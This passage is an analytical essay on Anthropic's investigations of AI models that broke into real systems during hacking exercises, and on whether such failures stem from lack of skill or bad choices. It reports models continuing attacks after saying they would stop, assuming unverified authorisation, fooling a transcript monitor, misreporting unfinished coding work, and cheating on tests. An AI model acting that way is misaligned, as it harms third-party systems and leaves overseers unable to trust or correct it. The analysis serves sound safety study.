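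Anthropic's evidence for bias includes the model's own admissions. When asked about its reasoning, the model admitted at least some bias every time and complete bias in 60% of answers. But the question told the model that it had treated one side's evidence as decisive and explained away the other's, so the admissions could be sycophancy. A second result is stronger evidence. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those 225 it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plans.

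The model eventually recognised a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that its latest model behaved best. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. If each additional ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 52% chance of stopping within 130 actions. If the chances are not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

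The reruns do show that it mattered whether the model recognised the company. When Anthropic replaced the company with a fictional one, the rate fell to zero. When Anthropic added to the model's reasoning a statement that the situation was real, the model always stopped.

Permission to quit took effect even earlier. Anthropic added an instruction allowing the model to end the task without penalty if a fault made it impossible and the model gave a valid reason. The model then always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When Anthropic gave the same permission later, when the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

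This is the best evidence for a technical fault in the set-up, because the test had removed the target and given the model no approved way to say so. Being unable to finish the task doesn't excuse the break-in, since it didn't give the model permission to attack other systems. But the fault makes it less likely that the model had a settled wish to break into things. The break-in is hard to label because the label depends on why the model believed in the replica. If the belief was sincere, it was the model's main error, but if the model adopted it because it wanted to continue, it was part of a bad choice. Anthropic's tools found signs of the second explanation in only 10 of the 210 answers in which the model carried on.

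### Opus 4.7: a real company, assumed to be in scope

Opus 4.7's behaviour needs a different explanation, because the model didn't think its target was simulated. Its reasoning mentioned a real website with real users, and when asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the system. It seems to have reasoned that because the company shared the target's name and was reachable from the exercise, the organisers must have arranged it.

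The model's behaviour depended on this supposed permission. It acted on the company's system in 69% of reruns, and adding a record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice on the company's site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read from the system and changed nothing. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

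Opus 4.7 could recognise that its actions were not permitted. It always acknowledged this when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. This is strong evidence against a capability error, although the question again contains a strong hint. Unprompted, the model raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

So its main failure was that it didn't check. The strongest argument for a technical mistake is that the prompt omitted the scope and the test's designers had picked a fictional name too close to a real one. An occasional lapse is unlikely, given the 1.5% figure. A bad choice seems more likely, especially because the model estimated, on average, a 25% probability that the company had no connection to the exercise. If it had a similar estimate before anyone asked for one, going ahead fits the legal meaning of recklessness.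 It may instead have assumed, without considering the question, that it was allowed to attack any system it could reach. In that case, the remedy is to teach it to check.

### Opus 4.6: a model that tried to give up

Anthropic has examined the fourth incident in less depth. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, recognized that the task was now impossible, and used the command for abandoning the task. The command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

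The broken command was a technical fault, and the model was right to recognise that the task was impossible. But it could still have refrained from attacking anyone, even though it couldn't end the session. The model never described the environment as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. In about 1% it considered that they might belong to somebody else, and it didn't question whether it had permission in any of them. This could be a bad choice about whether to check, as with Opus 4.7, or a capability error in an unfinished model. Anthropic hasn't published the reruns that might show which it was.

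### The companies' part

The open connection was a technical fault in the larger system of model, prompt and test environment. Neither company knew about it, but Anthropic accepts that checking the internet paths beforehand or monitoring the runs live might have prevented the incidents. Neither company has published the facts needed to tell whether the failure to do so was a lapse or a poorly judged trade-off.

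Omitting the scope from the prompt also seems to have mattered. In November, Anthropic published Siren, a test that tempted models to use resources outside their permitted environment. Stating the rules reduced the attempts, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) ("Anthropic tried to make Claude break the rules"). Mythos 5 still misused such resources in 25.8% of scenarios, the highest rate among the six models.

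Anthropic made one decision during training, when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and these rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second version's training left out these tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and there was weak evidence that the impossible tasks made models lazy. Anthropic chose the second version and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake "stemming from imperfect information".

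That decision might have been reasonable at the time, though it gave usability more weight than a small warning sign. In a later comparison, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises of this kind averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, while the final model averaged about 4.1, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic found no single root cause for the bias.

### How far to trust the second verdict

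Anthropic acknowledges that all of its methods have weaknesses. Besides the limits of written reasoning and self-reports discussed above, an edited transcript never exactly reproduces the original situation, and in a rerun that starts halfway through, the model may copy misbehaviour already in the transcript. Language models did most of the scoring, and people couldn't check all of it. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

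Anthropic says it trusts the models' reasoning and their answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with these. That is a little uncomfortable, since the models' reasoning misled Anthropic in July. It also misled a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to judge that no harm was being done. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

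The verdict also covers very few runs. Anthropic tried to make up for this with staged exercises, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said that something about the situation was fake, which was true in these exercises. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an outlier, but several older models scored worse in a separate set of 12 scenarios designed to bring out biased reasoning. Its bias may therefore have been less unusual than the actions that bias led to.

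Anthropic has a financial interest in how these incidents are judged. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in early November that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever. The finding that its models were biased and reckless goes against that interest, which makes it more credible than the July verdict. The more reassuring claims in the assessment deserve more caution: that this isn't a new kind of misalignment, that it is unlikely in ordinary use, and that newer models are better. Anthropic's own data include an exception to the last claim, since Opus 5 held back less often than the original model when placed in the internal research model's transcript. The company also argues for slowing the development of the most advanced AI and cites these incidents in support, so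 a serious verdict is not entirely against its interests.

Outsiders can check part of the work because Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript. METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended.

METR does not appear to have reported its findings by early November, so whether it agrees with either verdict is unknown. Two of its other publications are easy to confuse with this investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November report, on the speed of Anthropic's research, is separate from its inquiry into the hacking incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's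 Risk Report*, assessed a different document for METR and relied on that document alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to establish whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances and how its motives arose from training. METR says outside experts should be able to analyse training data to answer the second question. In describing the agreement, Anthropic doesn't say whether METR can do this in its investigation.

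## Whether the three categories can be kept apart

Anthropic explained the same seven runs in two different ways within six weeks. New experiments account for most of the change, so the change isn't evidence that the labels are faulty. But every label depends on separating a system's aim from its ability to pursue it, and there are serious arguments that investigators can't always do this, however much evidence they collect.

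### One action, several explanations

Suppose the hospital assistant can either query a kidney patient's dose (option A) or order 50 mg (option B), and it always picks B. An investigator might explain this with a score for each option, which represents the assistant's preferences, and a rule for choosing between them, which represents its skill. At least three explanations of this kind fit the assistant's behavior.

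| Score for A | Score for B | How the assistant chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | It takes the option with the highest score | B |
| 0 | −1 | It takes the option with the lowest score | B |
| 0 | 0 | It always orders the usual dose, whatever the scores | B |

An assistant that scores B higher and picks the highest-scoring option makes a bad choice, because it prefers to have the order placed and acts effectively on that preference. If it scores A higher but picks the lowest-scoring option, it prefers the right action but reliably acts against that preference, which would be a technical fault or a lack of skill. If every score is zero, it has no preferences, and it makes little sense to ask what it gave weight to.

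Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They call an agent's way of choosing, including all its rationality and biases, its "planner". For any behaviour and any set of preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences. The proof is almost trivial, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the preferences are.

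More observation doesn't help, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. This also limits what investigators can learn by changing a prompt and rerunning the model, because rerunning it only produces more behaviour. If the assistant queries the dose when the prompt is changed so that nothing depends on closing the order, an investigator can explain this by giving A the higher score in that situation. But she can explain it equally well by reversing both the scores and the way of choosing, or by adding an exception to the fixed rule.

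When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the preferences and the planner together. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and picks the actions that serve its preferences worst. The explanation in which the agent wants nothing is close to the simplest possible, because it contains little beyond the information that any explanation needs to reproduce the behaviour.

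They also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find sensible is longer than these because it has to specify every bias and its size. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. All these results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the favoured explanation is a single symbol.

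They conclude that anyone who infers preferences needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these. Their paper is about human preferences, but the proof doesn't depend on the agent being human. An investigator who starts out thinking the competent assistant is 999 times as likely as the perverse one should still think so after a million reruns, because both explanations predict exactly the same results.

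### Evidence besides behaviour

Besides observing an AI system's behaviour, investigators can examine and alter its internal activity, and they may have records of its training. This evidence helps, but interpreting it also takes assumptions.

If the developer rewarded the assistant for closing orders, it is more plausible that the assistant wants to close them. But this assumes that a model comes to want whatever earned it rewards, and it may have learned something that merely coincided with them. Evidence from inside the model also depends on interpretation. A researcher might find activity that rises as an order nears completion, and a later step that favours whichever option raises that activity. This looks like wanting to close the order, but the researcher has to interpret the activity as representing something good rather than something bad.

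She could test this interpretation by training the model to plan better. If the assistant's aim is to close orders, it should then close them more efficiently. If its aim is to query the dose but its planning defeats that aim, it should start querying the dose. The test works only if the training improves the planning without changing the aims, which she would have to check separately.

These assumptions are still much weaker than a guess about motives from a single action, and an investigator can test some of them against each other. People make similar assumptions every day. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and irrationality, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. But they also cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Assumptions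 that work for people may also fail for AI systems. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results in a way that looked like deception, but it was responding to planted text that it took for an attack.

The theorem therefore rules out any method for assigning a label from behaviour alone. It is a weaker objection to the classification itself, because nobody seriously proposes that the assistant wants to give safe doses but reliably does the opposite. Cases are harder to classify when a lack of skill and a misplaced priority are both plausible explanations.

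### Work that only looks finished

Such cases may be common because a single training process produces both a model's skills and its priorities. When a grader rewards a piece of work, training strengthens whatever in the network helped produce it, whether that was knowledge, effort or a knack for impressing graders. If a habit formed this way causes an error, the error may not have a lack of skill or a misplaced priority as a separate cause.

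*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a habit of this kind in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The author had used both for many long, difficult jobs. On large tasks with loosely worded goals, the models often skipped parts and then presented the work as complete, with long lists of what they had done.

In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it partway through a job. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they tested the old code. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the author asked whether it had converted the program, it said it hadn't.

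The author often couldn't tell whether such failures were problems of alignment or of capability. For example, the models often dropped some of a task's constraints when these were complicated. The author suspects that they partly didn't understand the constraints and partly didn't check them, perhaps because training hadn't penalized this. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, but the author attributes this mostly to its larger context (1 million tokens instead of 200,000). Models tend to leave work incomplete late in a long job, so the larger context delayed the problem without much changing the underlying tendency.

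The post's author blames the habit mainly on training with hard-to-check tasks, where graders can end up rewarding the appearance of success. This is one person's account of two models that Anthropic has since replaced, and the author acknowledges using them on unusually hard work. The author also gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year. But the account is detailed, and it is plausible that graders would reward appearances on such tasks.

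The definitions used here can partly separate the categories in this case. Leaving the conversion unfinished may have been a capability error, but describing it misleadingly was a second decision, and an honest summary needed little programming skill. The model's frank answer afterwards shows that it could recognise the gap when asked, but it may not have recognised it when it wrote the summary.

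### The drone and the hats

The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* claims that many apparently stupid errors are really problems with a system's goals. One example is "hallucination", when a model makes things up. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training encourages guessing. If a wrong answer lost half a point, guessing would lose 0.125 points on average, and "I don't know", still at 0, would score better.

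A model that doesn't know the answer can't be expected to give it, but it may well be able to say that it doesn't know. If it can tell that it is guessing and still presents the guess as fact, it makes a bad choice as well as a capability error. If it can't tell, the error is entirely one of capability.

The essay's main example is harder to place in one category. An army trains a drone to shoot soldiers, but in the training pictures every soldier wears a hat and every civilian is bareheaded. The drone learns to shoot people in hats, and it shoots a child wearing one. According to the essay, this drone is misaligned, whereas one that can't aim is merely incapable.

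Under the definitions used here, the label depends on whether the drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians by anything other than their hats. If it can but targets hats anyway, it makes a bad choice. If it only learned to recognise hats, it had no way to decide correctly, and the shooting is a capability error. But in that case its wrong goal and its missing concept are the same thing, stored in the same weights. The label "capability error" is technically correct but could mislead an engineer into thinking that the drone had the right goal.

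A reader of the essay objected that if all its examples count as misalignment, the word covers any departure from ideal behaviour, including ordinary bugs. The objection seems fair, since the essay concedes that a coding agent that deletes files may not understand that the user wants to keep them, and this is a lack of understanding even if training caused it.

### Patterns across many runs

Skills and priorities can be separated even when they have the same origin. A doctor may get both her knowledge of drugs and her reluctance to question a consultant from medical school. Her hospital can still find out which of them led to a wrong dose, for instance by checking what she orders when the consultant is away.

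*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes something similar for work that only looks finished. In a single run, the difference between misalignment and a lack of capability is very difficult to identify and "maybe undefined", but it could show in how the behaviour varies with the difficulty of the task, the level of oversight and what the model stands to gain. The invented rates below show how often a model might falsely claim to have finished a job.

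| Explanation | Easy task, checked | Easy task, unchecked | Hard task, checked | Hard task, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't recognise unfinished work | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| It puts appearances first | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Both | 5% | 5% | 10% | 40% |

"Checked" here means that the model expects somebody to examine the work. If the model can't recognise unfinished work, this expectation shouldn't change its claims much. If it is mostly trying to make its work look good, it should make fewer false claims when it expects them to be discovered.

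In the bottom row, 100 hard, unchecked runs produce 40 false claims, and about 30 of them would not have occurred if the AI had expected a check. Misplaced priorities therefore contribute to about three quarters of these false claims. Nobody can tell which 30 they are, and there may be no fact about whether a particular run is one of them. An investigator could still reasonably write that an incident of this kind was "probably a bad choice".

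This comparison works only if the task stays the same while the oversight changes. Redwood's author found the habit worst on tasks that are hard to check, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. Graders would have given poorer feedback on those tasks in training, so the models may really be less skilled at them.

Even a well-controlled change to a test can produce an ambiguous result. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general. It often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. When the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped copying them. The investigators concluded that it had shown poor judgement and wasn't deliberately cheating. But the written statement was a form of oversight as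 well as a reminder, so a model that cheats only when it doesn't have to admit it would probably have stopped too.

The same post reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated blatantly at puzzles, and that prompts rarely stopped it. When it played against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. This is good evidence that it could play honestly, though it doesn't explain why an opponent mattered.

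### A model with two minds

These comparisons assume that the model has some belief or priority to find. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises a doubt about this, which it credits mostly to Jack Lindsey. A model may be "split-brained", holding a belief at one word of its text but not at another. One part of the network might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The helpful character a model plays may also be unaware of influences from the network underneath.

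If so, there may be no single answer to whether the model knew that 50 mg was too much. If a model has the kidney rule in one part of its network but doesn't use it in another, its decision seems to fit the definitions of both a capability error and a bad choice, or of neither.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) gave an account of belief that doesn't require finding a particular object inside the head. In his method, the intentional stance, an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On his account, if this predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs, and they are whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

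Dennett considers the objection that this makes it too easy for something to count as having beliefs. His example is the lectern he is speaking from, which might be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. This interpretation correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett replies that we already knew it would do nothing and tailored its beliefs to fit, so the interpretation doesn't help us predict anything new. Interpreting a chess computer or a person this way helps us predict a great deal.

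This reply also rules out some of the explanations in the theorem. Scores that an investigator copies from known behaviour predict nothing about a new situation, just like the lectern's desires. But the perverse assistant behaves exactly like the competent one, so prediction can't rule it out. Dennett excludes such cases by starting from perfect rationality and lowering his estimate only as far as the evidence requires. That starting point is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say everybody needs.

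Some of his other starting points apply less well to AI systems. He observes that people are rightly sceptical when someone who watched a gun being loaded says he didn't know it was loaded. A language model may not use a fact that is in its context, so exposure to a fact is weaker evidence of knowledge for a model than for a person. There is also no agreed list of what a model ought to want, comparable to survival, food and comfort for people.

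### When a motive is a real pattern

Model forensics takes a similar approach, defining a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for whether such a factor is real. A pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item, even if the description has to include some exceptions.

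Suppose the assistant handles 100 orders for kidney patients and places the full dose in 12. One investigator says that it follows the kidney rule but makes random slips. A full description of the record must then identify the 12 slips, which takes about 50 bits because there are roughly 10¹⁵ ways to pick 12 orders from 100. Another investigator says that it follows the rule unless the pharmacy is closed and a query would leave the order open overnight. The pharmacy was closed for 13 of the orders, and the assistant placed the full dose in 10 of those and in 2 others. This description therefore has 5 exceptions, the 3 other orders from when the pharmacy was closed and the 2 full doses from when it was open. Identifying them takes about 26 bits, and specifying the condition from a list of 1,000 takes another 10. The second description is shorter, at about 36 bits in total.

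The pattern is therefore real, but a motive might not be the cause. The software that sends queries may fail at night, so the investigator has to rule out a technical fault before she blames the assistant's priorities.

Two investigators may also find different patterns that are equally good. Dennett imagines two people who interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires. Both predict her behaviour well, but they disagree about some crucial actions, and each treats the failures of their own interpretation as noise. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought such differences were harmless, like those between the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett disagrees because the two interpretations can predict different actions, and he thinks there may be no deeper fact that shows which is right. One investigator could therefore dismiss an action as a slip while the other treats it as evidence of a motive.

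He accepts a similar result for people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. In *True Believers* he compares describing such a person's beliefs to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. There is no fact about exactly what the person believes, though there are objective facts about when and why this happens. He thinks radically different but equally good interpretations of human beings are a negligible problem in practice.

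That may be too optimistic for language models if they are as divided as Lindsey suggests. Even then, an investigator can sometimes classify a failure. If a short, neutral reminder regularly makes the assistant apply the kidney rule, the rule was available to it, whichever part of the network stored it. If small changes in wording change the assistant's answers and actions in unrelated ways, the investigator should leave the failure unclassified and report what she changed and what happened.

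### Labels as guides to remedies

A label can be useful if it leads people to the right remedy, even if it doesn't describe anything deep about a system. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a coding agent that deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused and only wanted to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

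Sometimes engineers can choose a remedy without deciding which category an error belongs to. If poor grading in training causes work that only looks finished, better grading should teach models to do more of the work and stop rewarding them for pretending. Remedies applied after training seem to be less complete. A Redwood Research author used checklists, separate reviewers and tailored prompts, and estimates that they solved about 80% of one part of the problem and 50% of another. These measures also slowed the work.

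In other cases, the remedy for one kind of failure makes another kind worse. Training the drone to aim better would help if poor aim were its only fault, but if it also targets hats, it would kill more people. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that this conflict runs through alignment research. They distinguish harms from incompetence, such as a model repeating false information, from harms from misdirected competence, where a capable system pursues the wrong ends. Reducing hallucination makes a model more competent, which guards against the first kind of harm, but people worried about the second may not want it without further safeguards. Likewise, a model that understands its own situation better may make fewer mistakes but also be better at deceiving its overseers or hiding its abilities in tests.

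They concede that some measures serve both purposes, such as filtering harmful material out of training data or having outsiders test models. But outside testing can go wrong if testers look for the wrong thing, for example by checking whether a model can copy itself when the real concern is bias against a group of people. They don't measure how large the conflict is. One question they leave for future research is how often reducing hallucination also improves the skills a model would need for deception.

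If their argument is right, it supports using labels more than it undermines it. If remedies never conflicted, a cautious company could apply all of them without knowing which failure it had. When they do conflict, a wrong label can lead the company to choose a remedy that does damage. But the company can't choose a remedy from the label for one incident alone, because retraining a model also changes its behaviour in other situations.

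The hospital can also choose a remedy without being certain which explanation is right. Suppose more medical training would prevent 10 harmful orders a year if the assistant lacks the kidney rule. If the assistant knows the rule and overrides it, the training might only make its unsafe orders look more convincing and cause 30 more harmful orders a year. The training is then worthwhile only if the chance of a bad choice is below 25%. An investigator can recommend the training if she puts that chance at 5%, and advise against it if she puts it at 60%. If her estimate is close to 25%, the hospital would do better to have a pharmacist approve every full dose for a kidney patient, which takes staff time but works whether or not the assistant knows the rule.
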